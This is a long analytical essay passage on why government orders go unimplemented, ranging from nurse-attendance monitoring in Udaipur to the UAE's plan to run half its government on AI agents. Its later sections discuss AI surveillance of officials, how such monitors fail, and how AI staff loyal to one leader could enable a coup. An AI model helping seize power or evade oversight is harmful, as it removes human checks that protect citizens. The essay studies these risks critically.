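These figures are for completion on schedule, so officials may have finished some projects later. The researchers also measured output differently in the two countries.

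Organisations within the same government performed very differently, so national poverty cannot be the whole explanation. In Nigeria, an organisation at the 75th percentile had a completion rate nearly three times that of one at the 25th. The organisations recruited from the same pool and followed the same civil service laws, and most had offices near each other in the capital. In Ghana the difference was much smaller, at 22%.

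Rasul and colleagues surveyed how each organisation managed its staff. Organisations completed more projects when they gave officials more autonomy, and fewer when they relied more on incentives and monitoring. One standard deviation more autonomy was associated with a 16% higher likelihood of completing a project in Nigeria and a 27% higher likelihood in Ghana. One standard deviation more incentives and monitoring was associated with a lower likelihood of starting a project, by 16% in Nigeria and 8% in Ghana.

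This fits poorly with the model in which officials resist when c > p × F, since monitoring should raise p and make them work. The causation may run the other way, with managers tightening supervision when projects are already going badly. But monitoring can also do harm if it takes up officials' time or stops them from adapting a plan when the drilling crew finds rock instead of water. The American officials Brehm and Gates studied mostly worked hard without much threat of punishment, and some Nigerian officials may be similar. Management as a whole still seems to matter. *Management, organizational performance, and task clarity* reports that, among 45 Ghanaian organisations, the better-managed ones completed more of their tasks.

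### The nurses of Udaipur

Attendance is easier to monitor than the progress of a dam. A 2003 survey in Udaipur, a district in the Indian state of Rajasthan, found that the average household lived about a mile from a public health facility. The smallest clinics, called subcentres, were supposed to be open six days a week but were closed 56% of the time, usually because the nurse was absent.

In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) studied an attempt to reduce absence among nurses. Seva Mandir, a local charity, had already halved teacher absence in its own schools by monitoring attendance and tying pay to it. In late 2005 it agreed with the government to try a similar scheme for nurses, in which Seva Mandir would record attendance and the government would impose the penalties.

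In January 2006 the district ordered every nurse to be at her subcentre on Mondays. Among subcentres with one nurse, the researchers randomly chose 33 for monitoring and left 39 as a comparison group. In a smaller experiment, second nurses, who were on yearly contracts, were monitored three days a week. At 9 a.m., around midday and at 3 p.m., each monitored nurse had to sign a register on the clinic wall and stamp it with a password-protected machine that printed the time and date.

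A nurse who missed more than half her monitored days in a month would lose pay for each recorded absence. If she did so again in a second month, the government would suspend her. She could therefore miss half her monitored days without penalty.

The researchers measured attendance through unannounced visits instead of relying on the registers. From May to October 2006, monitored nurses in one-nurse clinics were present on 59% of Mondays, compared with 30% in the comparison group. From November to the following June, attendance was 43% in both groups. By July 2007, the monitored nurses were turning up less often than the comparison group.

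The official records showed no more absences than before but more "exempt days", on which a nurse said she had been at a meeting or doing health work elsewhere. Her supervisors at a larger health centre, who also controlled her pay, were supposed to verify these claims. Official meetings had not increased, but nurses reported more surveys and immunisation work in the villages, which nobody could check. The supervisors would not give the researchers their lists of exempt days. Time clocks also began to break, and some looked as though somebody had thrown them at a wall.

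Banerjee and colleagues think the health officials were caught between the head of the district, who wanted the scheme, and the nurses, who pressed them to end it. Cancelling it would have been embarrassing, since it required nurses to come to work only half the time. It was easier to approve nurses' excuses for absence, which left every rule in force and gave the head of the district no grounds for disciplining anyone.

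The model of resistance needs another term to describe this. Let a be the chance that a supervisor actually applies the penalty once the clock has recorded an absence. The nurse stays at home when

c > p × a × F

Suppose c is 10, p is 0.9 and F is 30. If supervisors always apply the penalty, the right side is 27 and she goes to work. If they apply it one time in five, the right side falls to 5.4 and she stays at home, even though the clock works as well as before. The charity had raised p, but it had no control over a.

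Attendance was also only part of the problem, because the number of patients did not rise while the nurses were coming to work. Villagers may have given up on public clinics, or not had time to notice the change. Many also distrusted the nurses, whom they suspected of caring only about sterilisation. Even if the scheme had lasted and kept nurses at work, they might have had few patients to treat.

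### Smartcards in Andhra Pradesh

A bigger project in another Indian state, Andhra Pradesh, went much better. The state ran a set of small pensions and a public employment scheme that guaranteed rural households 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials reported how much each person had worked and often controlled the workers' post office accounts. If a worker had earned 100 rupees, an official could report 150, hand over 90 and keep 60. Some officials also claimed wages for people who had done no work or did not exist.

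The state began to issue smartcards linked to bank accounts and fingerprints. Banks hired women in the villages to hand out the cash. A worker put her card into a machine, scanned a finger and got her money and a printed receipt. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the government to randomise the order in which subdistricts got the system. They compared 112 early subdistricts with 45 late ones in an area of about 19 million people.

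Senior officials wanted all payments to use the new system, but after two years only about half of those in the early subdistricts did. Even so, workers got their wages 5.8 to 10 days sooner. Households earned 24% more from the employment scheme while the government spent no more on it, and the researchers estimate that theft and other leakage fell by 41%. In the study area, this reduction was worth about $38.5 million a year, while the new payment system cost about $4 million a year to run.

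More people also got work. Officials could no longer collect wages in a villager's name without her fingerprint, and they seem to have responded by giving villagers real jobs.

Muralidharan and colleagues contrast their results with the nurse experiment and stress that the government had already decided to carry out the smartcard policy at scale. The smartcards' design probably helped too, because it stopped local officials from handling the cash. The time clocks provided evidence of nurses' attendance but relied on their supervisors to act on it. Workers who wanted their wages had a reason to show up and give a fingerprint, and the banks earned a 2% commission on the payments they delivered, whereas nobody in Udaipur gained anything by reporting an absent nurse.

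Local officials still resisted, trying to influence whom the banks hired and citing problems that the cards were supposedly causing. They told political leaders so many bad stories about the project that the government nearly scrapped it in 2013. The government kept the cards partly because the researchers could show that about nine in ten users preferred them. Other states may find the project hard to copy because Andhra Pradesh already had more administrative capacity than many of them, as VoxDev's *Smartcards for smarter payments* points out.

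### Capability traps

The nurse scheme officially continued after it had stopped working. Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews, who study development, think whole governments can get stuck in a similar way, adopting reform after reform without performing any better. They call this a capability trap.

*Looking Like a State* (Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews, 2012) describes two ways this happens. The first is isomorphic mimicry, in which a government copies the outward forms of successful states to "camouflage a persistent lack of function". Suppose a donor offers money to countries that set up an anti-corruption agency. A government can collect the money by passing a law, renting an office and appointing a director. An investigation of ministers would make enemies and bring in no extra money, so the agency investigates nobody, and the donor still reports a successful reform.

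The other is premature load bearing, which means giving a weak organisation more work than it can handle. *Capability Traps?* argues that an organisation's capability can weaken or even collapse under such demands. For example, an office that can properly check 100 claims a month might suddenly receive 300. Its staff start approving claims without reading them, people who submit false claims notice, and soon the office cannot properly check even the original 100.

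Udaipur's clinics fit the first description well. They had trained nurses, a sensible three-tier system and an attendance policy with penalties, yet most sick people went elsewhere for care. But the theory is harder to test than to illustrate, because it is easy to call a reform mimicry once it has failed. Andhra Pradesh also adopted fashionable technology, and it reached only half its target. However, it switched a village to the new system only after at least 40% of recipients there had enrolled, and it kept paying people who had no cards, so the system did not have to carry the full load at once.

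### The limits on a well-advised leader

Suppose a leader orders 1,000 new clinics. She has the money to build 800, enough nurses to staff 500, and enough inspectors to visit 200 regularly. She will get at most 500 working clinics, and she will know what is happening in only 200 of them. Even a brilliant adviser could only help her decide where to put the 500, because no advice could supply the missing nurses by next year.

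Most governments probably do much less than they could, however, so good advice could still achieve a lot. The donors' rule in Ghana required no new engineers, and Nigeria's better organisations did far more than its worse ones with recruits from the same pool. A captured leader could benefit from such improvements as much as any other leader. But the improvements can take years. Andhra Pradesh started its smartcard project in 2006, had to restart it in eight districts in 2010, and was still far from finished there two years later.

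*Mann, war, and cyberspace* warns that a state's reach, or infrastructural power, can become "the vehicle for despotic ends", especially in wartime. For example, a government that can find all its pensioners to pay them can also find them for other reasons. AI agents might expand a government's capacity to process and inspect paperwork much faster than it could train people to do that work, but clinics would still need nurses on site.

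## Agencies strong enough to go their own way: the Post Office, the Department of Agriculture and the FDA

A very capable agency can also frustrate a leader, because people outside government may come to trust it more than they trust the politicians in charge of it. In 1905 Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester at the US Department of Agriculture, wanted to take control of the national forest reserves from the Department of the Interior. Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, opposed the transfer. Two years earlier he had called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud" on the House floor, and members had voted with him. This time Pinchot won, with the support of women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. He then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that the new law did not mention.

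Carpenter (2001), in *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, uses this story to introduce bureaucratic autonomy, an agency's ability to follow its own course against the wishes of elected leaders. By his definition, an agency is autonomous when politicians and interest groups know what it is doing and would prefer something else, but let it go ahead. Caughey et al. (2009) point out that other scholars use the term in conflicting senses.

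Carpenter thinks an agency needs three things to become autonomous. Its officials must want something different from what politicians want, because otherwise politicians have nothing to defer to. The officials must have shown that they can do the job. They also need a good reputation among many kinds of people outside government, so that no single party or industry can take away the agency's support. That reputation must be for something politicians cannot easily get elsewhere.

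His main evidence that politicians deferred is that officials acted first and Congress gave in later. Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the Department of Agriculture, campaigned for a food and drug law for 20 years, and Congress voted his bill down several times. By 1906 he had the support of more than 100 organisations, from the American Medical Association to the Women's Christian Temperance Union, and Congress passed a law that he and his colleagues had written. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) stresses that mid-level bureau chiefs were behind such laws. According to American Affairs, many of them served for decades under both parties, which gave them time to build alliances.

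Pinchot's case is a less impressive example of agency independence because President Theodore Roosevelt also wanted the forests moved. Pinchot was defying the leaders of Congress but not the president.

### The Post Office and the Interior Department

The Post Office was an unlikely place for autonomy, because politicians had long used its jobs to reward their supporters. But its officials also policed the mail, and they were the main force behind laws against pornography in 1873 and lotteries in 1890. Prohibitionists, wealthy anti-vice societies and doctors who opposed abortion backed them. Carpenter writes that after 1905, Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn this policing against their political opponents, and postal officials openly refused.

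The Post Office Department usually started a new service as a small experiment. It began delivering mail to farms in 1891, but Congress resisted its larger proposals while the department was running a large deficit. As officials reduced the deficit, they won more support. In 1910, three years after a financial panic, they got permission to run savings banks and defeated attempts by bankers' associations to limit their discretion. In 1912 Congress authorized a parcel service and gave them unprecedented freedom to set its prices.

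The Interior Department had more formal power than either of the others. It managed vast areas of public land and paid billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, so people in every state depended on it. But a veterans' organisation and congressional Republicans largely dictated its pension policy, and it lost control of the forests to Pinchot. In 1902 Congress gave it more than $100 million to irrigate dry land in the West. Within about a decade it had squandered the money, and Congress put its projects under outside review.

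This comparison counts against explaining agencies' autonomy by their size or scientific expertise, because Agriculture was one of the smallest departments and the Post Office had few scientists. Carpenter also argues that hiring on merit was not enough to make an agency autonomous, which suggests that the removal of job protections in 2026 is only one of the things that determine how strong American agencies are. However, the comparison covers only three departments, and it is easier to recognise an agency's good reputation after the agency has won.

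### The FDA's veto over new drugs

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the subject of Carpenter's later book *Reputation and Power* (2010), eventually became responsible for enforcing Wiley's law. In 1937 a toxic medicine killed about 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to give the agency evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within a fixed time, the drug could go on sale.

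In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the FDA, received an application for a sedative called thalidomide. She repeatedly told the company that its evidence was incomplete, and each time the review period restarted. Late in 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, which it caused in thousands of babies. Kelsey had withheld a clearance, much as Colonel Kim did in Seoul when he kept asking what the helicopters were for.

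The episode made her a national hero. In 1962 Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval. Carpenter found that in the 1950s FDA staff had already been judging whether drugs worked, so Congress was partly ratifying existing practice.

A company that disagrees with the FDA about one drug has good reason to avoid a dispute, because it will need the agency's approval for the next one. Carpenter also says the agency has power over how people think about medicine. Researchers around the world, including many who don't have to obey the FDA, now test drugs in the phases it helped to define.

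Protecting a reputation can also distort an agency's decisions. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, the public hears about it, but patients who die while waiting for a good one are much harder to identify. In the late 1980s AIDS activists drew attention to those patients, partly by protesting outside the agency's headquarters, and the FDA found ways to release some drugs faster. An agency that relies on outside support has to keep its supporters happy, so it is less independent than it appears to the president.

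### Autonomy or delegation?

Critics think Carpenter mistook delegation for autonomy. If Congress likes what an agency is doing, it has no reason to interfere, and the agency will seem independent until it does something Congress dislikes.

Rural mail delivery is the critics' best case. In the mid-1890s Congress kept voting money for it while the postmaster general, Wilson Bissell, refused to spend it. When the service grew, the routes went where Republicans needed them. The critics estimate that from 1895 to 1898, a first-term Republican who had only just taken a seat from a Democrat and wanted to keep it got about 17 routes, while a Democrat who had only just taken a seat from a Republican got two. Even John Wanamaker, the postmaster general who started the experiment, later called Congress the "real boss" of the department.

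Carpenter (2001), in *The Political Foundations of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, replies that Bissell was reacting to the stinginess of Congress, which had offered $10,000 when Wanamaker asked for $6 million. Postal officials also helped generate the farmers' petitions for routes that put pressure on Congress. Petitions arrived in large numbers only after 1898, when two officials made a petition a condition of getting a route. Carpenter also cites a finding that 79% of the powers Congress delegated between 1947 and 1992 went to existing agencies. Theories of delegation, by contrast, usually assume that Congress creates and empowers an agency at the same moment, which leaves the agency no chance to build a reputation first.

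The critics probably have the stronger argument about rural delivery, because Congress wanted it. Pinchot's fees are harder for them to explain. Cannon's allies hated the fees and Congress could have abolished them, but it did little. In 1907 Congress did end the president's power to create new forest reserves in six western states, but Roosevelt and Pinchot added about 16 million acres of forest before Roosevelt signed the bill. Congress can always withdraw an agency's autonomy if it is willing to accept the political consequences, so the two sides partly disagree about how serious those consequences were.

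### Three dismissals in 2025 and 2026

Most of Carpenter's early cases are about Congress. Trump's second term is a test of whether reputation also protects an agency from the president.

Investors, employers, unions and economists of both parties use the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures, and nobody else produces a full substitute. That should have protected the bureau, but Trump fired its head, Erika McEntarfer, over weak figures released in August 2025, which included a cut of 258,000 jobs to the estimates for May and June. He claimed without evidence that someone had rigged them. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, called the dismissal groundless, but Trump did not reverse it.

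The bureau's allies had more influence over the choice of McEntarfer's successor. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni of the Heritage Foundation, who drew heavy criticism, some of it from conservative economists. The White House withdrew his name in September, and in January 2026 Trump chose Brett Matsumoto, an economist from the bureau. The bureau's reputation may have helped to protect its figures, even though it did not save McEntarfer's job.

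Susan Monarez had led the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for less than a month when the White House fired her on 27 August 2025. She said she had refused when Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told her to approve vaccine recommendations in advance and dismiss senior scientists. Kennedy disputed her account. Several of the agency's leaders resigned in protest, but this did not save her job. Trust in the CDC had split along party lines during the covid pandemic, so it no longer had the broad mix of supporters that Carpenter considers essential.

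The CDC's old allies did more to protect the vaccines than to protect the agency. The American Academy of Pediatrics published its own vaccination schedule, groups of states began to issue their own recommendations, and insurers promised to keep paying for the existing vaccines until the end of 2026. This probably limited the effect of Kennedy's changes, but it also gave doctors other sources of advice, which makes the CDC easier to do without.

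Neither dismissal seems to have led to a court ruling. McEntarfer had a four-year term, but the law let the president end it early without giving a reason. Monarez had no guaranteed term.

Governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve for 14 years, and by law the president can remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 the head of the federal housing agency accused one governor, Lisa Cook, of committing mortgage fraud before she joined the board. She denies it, and prosecutors have not charged her. Trump, who had been demanding lower interest rates, announced he was removing her. No president had tried to fire a governor before in the bank's 111 years. A district court let her keep working, and the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four on 29 June 2026, on the narrow ground that Trump had not given her proper notice and a chance to respond.

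On the same day, the Court ruled six to three that Trump could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Roll Call's *Supreme Court stops Trump firing of Fed board member* (2026) reports that the ruling effectively ended the protections for most other independent agencies. The Fed is so far the only exception to the rule that presidents may remove such officials at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). The government had not asked the Court to strike down the Fed's protection.

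On paper, the trade commission's members had been about as secure as the Fed's governors. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court's majority justified treating the Fed differently by citing its "unique historical status and role" and a tradition of independent central banking that began before the Constitution. In dissent, Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. As with the Interior Department and its rivals, formal powers mattered less than whether others thought the agency was special. In 2001 Carpenter had described the trade commission as a body that took its orders from Congress and made little policy of its own. But in Cook's case it was judges who deferred, and they could do so only because a statute gave her grounds to sue.

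Cook may still lose her job, because the justices did not decide what counts as cause. In August 2026 the White House told her that Trump was again considering firing her, according to CBS News' *Trump mounts new effort to oust Lisa Cook from Fed board*. It then set up a committee of three Trump officials to examine the allegations. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) quotes her lawyer calling the process "a façade designed to obscure a predetermined decision". The hearing is due to take place on 14 December whether or not she attends.

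### Resisting in the open

Haldeman could sit on Nixon's orders only while Nixon did not know for sure. Pinchot did the opposite and mailed out more than nine million circulars a year. Open resistance cannot rely on secrecy, so it has to make punishment unlikely. In the model used for the Udaipur nurses, where a is the chance that a superior applies the penalty, p is then 1, and an official resists when

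c > a × F

Suppose she would lose c = 20 by obeying and the penalty is F = 100. If a is 0.9, the right side is 90 and she obeys. If she has so many outside allies that a falls to 0.1, the right side is 10 and she resists.

Allies can make a leader less likely to punish an official by making the punishment politically damaging. President William Howard Taft fired Gifford Pinchot, the head of the Forest Service, in January 1910 for publicly attacking the interior secretary, but the agency kept control of the national forests. The firing deepened Taft's split with Pinchot's ally Theodore Roosevelt, who ran against Taft in 1912, and Taft came third.

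How hard it is for a leader to act against an agency also depends on what the leader has to do. Trump needed nobody's consent to fire McEntarfer, and it took him a few hours. Cook was still in office 15 months after he first tried to remove her. A leader can also weaken an agency without firing anyone, by turning to rival experts. Roosevelt disagreed with Wiley about saccharin and preservatives, so in 1908 he appointed a board of outside scientists to review Wiley's work. The board overruled Wiley on one of the most common preservatives.

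Voters can at least judge open resistance, which they cannot do when an official quietly loses a file. But a popular agency can be wrong. The postal officials who refused to pursue Roosevelt's opponents also ran what Carpenter calls the most feared moral police the country had known.

Open resistance also takes far more preparation than covert delay. Any official can stall an order the day it arrives, but Wiley needed 20 years to build his coalition.

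## AI agents as government staff: the Emirati plan and the American debate

Frances Kelsey could hold up thalidomide because the FDA needed a person to review the application. The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, wants AI agents to do much of this kind of work. On 23 April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to agents within two years. The government would use them for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*.

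The order came from the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. His brother, Sheikh Mansour, oversees the project, and Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, runs it day to day. Ministers, directors general and departments will be judged partly on how quickly they adopt the technology and, according to The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, on how well they implement it.

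Quality is much harder to measure than speed. In May the cabinet told each ministry to form a team, headed by its own minister, to set targets and choose the indicators for judging the change, according to Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. A minister who is scored on adoption therefore helps decide what counts as adoption, and could favor indicators that are easy to meet.

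### What has happened since April

Officials spent most of the first seven months planning. On 12 May they were still working out what the project would require, according to Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (2026). The strategy part of the project began only in August, with a workshop for just over 100 officials (*UAE Launches Agentic AI Drive to Transform 50% of Government Operations*, 2026).

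The government launched its first four agents in May, at a retreat for more than 400 ministers and officials. They cover procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes them in fairly modest terms. The procurement agent "supports procurement teams", and the customer service agent finds information for human staff. Only the technical support agent, which "manages IT services", sounds as though it might run something by itself.

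| | Announced | Known to be in use by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services and operations | 50% by about April 2028 | No published share |
| Agents | Systems across every ministry | Four launched in May, plus about 140 assistants in the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs |
| Staff training | 80,000 employees | No published total |
| Mira, an assistant for the public | Available from March 2027 | Not yet available |
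| Shared platform, FedAI | Approved in November | First 17 partners have joined |

The wording of the target has also softened. In April, the agents were going to execute and decide. The strategy the cabinet approved on 25 November aims for models "supported by" agentic AI, according to Gulf News' *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). A clerk who asks an AI assistant to draft each letter could count as supported. The new wording may just be loose drafting, but it would make 50% easier to reach, much as cutting a policy down, as Bowen advises, makes it easier to get through.

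It is unclear what the 50% is a percentage of. Al Amir (2026) reports in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* that federal bodies completed 308 million digital transactions in a year through 1,633 services. If ministries converted the 817 services that people use least, they would reach half of the services while changing very few of the transactions.

Some of the other targets are hard to take literally. Al Gergawi wants 80,000 employees to produce as much as 800,000, according to Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government* (2026). To do ten times as much, each employee would have to hand 90% of her current work over to AI completely. He also wants decisions to become 100% more accurate, which is impossible for any office that already gets more than half of them right.

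The plan could still succeed. The Emirates have moved services online before, the ruling families support the project, and a ministry that wants to stall has few outside allies to protect it. Over-compliance may be a greater danger than stalling. Ministers are competing on a visible measure, promotions depend partly on AI training, and Al Gergawi has already said that he expects to beat the target, a promise similar to the one Larionov made about meat.

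The American government has not set a comparable target. It publishes inventories that count agencies' separate uses of AI rather than the share of government work that AI does. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in July 2025 that 11 agencies had listed 571 uses in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. An entry can be anything from a pilot project to a system that thousands of people rely on, so 1,110 uses could involve more of the government's work than the Emirati target of 50% of services, or much less. But the American lists name individual systems, which makes them easier to check than a percentage.

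### A president who reads everything

The main American debate is about control. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that practical limits have held presidents back more than law has. Rozenshtein, a law professor, learned while working at the Justice Department that nobody can really govern millions of employees, who can stall, misread an order, or not know what the president wants. He quotes Truman's prediction that Eisenhower would give orders as president and nothing would happen, and thinks AI could make that prediction obsolete.

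His title refers to the unitary executive theory, which holds that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who uses it. Courts have mostly considered the theory in cases about firing people. Rozenshtein thinks those cases were always secondary, because a president who won them all still could not supervise some 400 agencies.

AI would change this in steps. First, software would scan officials' emails, memos and chat messages for signs of dissent. Next, the White House would train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts until it could predict what he would want. Agencies would then run every memo, agenda and recommendation past the model. A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 big issues, but the model could also predict his views on minor ones, such as organic food labels. The president would occasionally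 check a few of the model's decisions to keep it accurate.

Rozenshtein gives an example he calls "real, not hypothetical". In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to classify replies to the "Fork in the Road" email about resigning. It then used AI to judge from employees' lists of their weekly accomplishments whether their work was essential.

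The first half of this example is reasonably well supported. WIRED reported in May 2025, from records it had seen, that DOGE staff had used Llama 2 on the replies. But they used it to work out how many people had accepted the offer, which is closer to counting than to testing loyalty. The second half has less support. NBC News reported in February 2025 that officials planned to feed the lists of accomplishments to an AI system, but WIRED could not establish whether Llama had processed them. The example therefore shows that the government was willing to run staff emails through a model, but not that it had used one to find dissenters. Rozenshtein is probably right that it could do so, since Llama 2 was already old in 2025 and current models can easily judge the tone of an email.

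Finding real resistance would be harder. Suppose officials write 10,000 memos in a week and 100 of them are attempts to obstruct the president. If software catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it flags 90 real cases and 495 false ones, so about 85% of the flagged memos are innocent. Someone has to check them all, and meanwhile other officials learn to write memos that the software won't flag. Officials can also avoid the software by talking in person.

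The president's spot checks would not catch much either. If the model gets 2% of a million decisions wrong, it makes 20,000 mistakes, yet a president who checks 50 decisions has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no mistakes. Delegating to the model creates another principal-agent problem, in which the agent is software and the people who choose its training data have a lot of influence.

I think Rozenshtein also separates law and practice too sharply. Don McGahn refused to have Mueller removed partly because the order might have been illegal, and Lisa Cook kept her seat at the Federal Reserve because a statute let her sue. Laws depend on people willing to act on them, so replacing those people would weaken the law too, which in one way strengthens his worry. But presidents have often been stopped by something other than disloyalty or ignorance. Software that read every email in the Pentagon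 might have exposed some of the stalling over Guantánamo, but Congress would still have blocked the transfers.

### When a ruler no longer needs people

Rozenshtein's president still has human staff. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025), published by Forethought, a research group in Oxford, considers what happens when a leader doesn't need them. It points out that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse his orders, as some of Yoon's officers did. If AI systems could do these jobs as well as people, and were built to be loyal to one person, this check on his power would disappear.

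Replacing only some of the people with AI could make an illegal operation much more likely to go ahead. Suppose the operation needs 20 people, each with an independent 0.9 chance of going along with it. The chance that all of them do is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If AI takes over 15 of the jobs and always complies, the chance rises to 0.9^5, or about 59%. The plotters would also have fewer people to keep quiet. As in Oakland, independence is a strong assumption, because people who see others refuse are more likely to refuse too. Replacing the first person who would have objected may therefore raise the chance of full compliance by more than this calculation implies.

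The argument depends on the AI being loyal to the leader rather than to the law and not refusing orders, which researchers have begun to test. Loyalty is partly a design choice. Davidson and his co-authors want developers and governments to build systems that will not help with a coup, and to let several independent groups check them. A government that buys agents before settling where their loyalty lies may find the question awkward to raise later, especially if the head of government is happy with how they behave.

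*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a plot. They argue that states look after their citizens partly because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight. If AI supplies the labour and most of the revenue, a government loses less by ignoring its citizens, even if every official means well and each decision to replace people with AI makes sense at the time.

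Oil states are a rough comparison. The Emirates have no personal income tax, and their citizens receive generous public services but have little say over who governs them. This suggests a state may still treat its citizens well when it doesn't need their money. The comparison supports the argument's claim about political power better than its claim about welfare.

Both arguments concern changes well beyond the current Emirati plan. Al Gergawi says AI will free people rather than replace them, and the government, which is training 80,000 employees, evidently still expects to need them.

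### Which friction would go

Delay is the most obvious problem that agents could reduce. An agent does not leave a file untouched for three weeks. It can also send 70 requests at once and ask again the day after a refusal, and such persistence made a large difference in Bowen's version of the Oakland model. But an agent can speed up only the part of a process that it controls. If a permit takes 40 days, of which staff work on it for ten and wait on somebody else for 30, an agent that did the staff's work instantly would save a quarter of the time. The Emirati strategy aims to save half. That will be possible where staff are waiting for another federal office with its own agents, but much less so where two parties disagree, as the EDA and World Airways did.

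AI agents would make monitoring much cheaper. The minister in the invented case, who could not afford a second inspector for every factory, could use software to compare every inspection form with electricity bills and accident reports. In September the Emirati cabinet approved an AI adviser with 32 assistants, and the adviser's tasks include checking whether ministries carry out decisions. Such a system might have detected that Ryazan was counting the same cattle twice.

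Better detection achieves little if nobody acts on it, as happened with the nurses' time clocks in Udaipur. A leader could let the software impose penalties automatically, but an honest official with a good excuse would then have to get the software to accept it or wait for somebody to overrule the penalty. In Nigeria, closer monitoring was associated with fewer finished projects, and monitoring by AI won't necessarily lead to more.

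AI could also relieve staff shortages in offices that mostly process documents. Lawrence and colleagues attributed much of the American government's failure to carry out its own AI orders to a lack of staff and expertise. An agent could have drafted those plans and inventories in an afternoon, but someone would still have had to know which systems the agency was using. AI is much less help to an office that needs nurses or drilling crews.

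### Which friction would stay, or appear

Approvals required by law would remain unless the law changed. If a statute requires 15 days' notice to Congress, the government still has to wait 15 days, even if an agent writes the notice in a second. Courts might become busier, because faster agencies would make more decisions for people to challenge, and AI can help people write the challenges.

Poor data is a different kind of obstacle. A clerk who knows that the land register is wrong in one district will telephone someone, while an agent may accept the register as it is. The Emirati cabinet seems aware of the problem, since it approved policies on official records and data sharing the same day it announced the project. Governments with paper files in several incompatible formats would first have to put their records in order, which is slow.

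Using vendors' AI makes a government depend on people it cannot give orders to. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that 17 partners have joined FedAI. *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI* (Ata, 2026) lists those that will train staff, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. A supplier can raise its prices, withdraw a model or object to how a customer uses it. The Emirates want at least 90% of their AI systems to run on secure government infrastructure, which would reduce this risk but not remove it. In August 2025 OpenAI offered American agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each. An agency that has reorganised its work around a product will be in a weak position when the price goes up.

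Agents also make mistakes, which compound over long tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a task has 50 steps, it completes the whole task correctly about 61% of the time (0.99^50), unless something catches the errors. Human clerks make mistakes too, but different clerks tend to make different ones. If all the agents use the same model and that model misapplies a rule, every applicant covered by the rule gets the wrong answer at once.

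The last problem is an agent that follows a bad order. Al Gergawi describes an AI agent as a team member who carries out tasks "exactly the way you want them done". But leaders often don't know exactly what they want, or ask for something that would not achieve it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a good warning even though it used a simple formula rather than AI. To recover welfare payments from people who had under-reported their income, the government took each person's yearly earnings from tax records and spread them evenly over the year. Somebody who earned $26,000 in six months and then lost her job would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the months when she was properly claiming benefits. Staff had previously checked such cases, but the checks were slow, and ministers who wanted savings would certainly have called them friction. The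 new system removed most of that work and sent out demands far faster, and the government raised about A$1.7 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

### The case for a faster government

Robodebt harmed people, but faster government can also help them. Poor workers in Andhra Pradesh were better off once smartcards sped up their wage payments. A clerk's freedom to resist tyranny does not help a family waiting for a visa or a disability payment. Even Rozenshtein calls himself "the farthest thing from an AI skeptic" and thinks governments should use AI to provide quicker and less biased services.

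Software can also leave better records than people do. Spoken orders like Nixon's are easy for aides to ignore and for leaders to deny. An agent that requires written instructions and logs each step would leave evidence of both the order and the response. This should discourage leaders from giving illegal orders and officials from quietly ignoring legal ones.

Who benefits from a log of the agents' decisions depends on who can read it. In October 2026 the Emirati government described a "control tower" for following its agents' decisions, according to Sky News Arabia's *الإمارات تكشف لأول مرة عن "برج مراقبة الوكلاء" لمتابعة قرارات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government*, writes that both AI systems and human reviewers will audit it continuously. If those reviewers answer to the people who run the project, the tower will help the government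 catch faulty agents but do little for a citizen with a complaint about the government. Experts interviewed for Computer Weekly's *UAE’s push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability* (2026) warned that policy documents are not enough and that the controls have to work inside the systems themselves.

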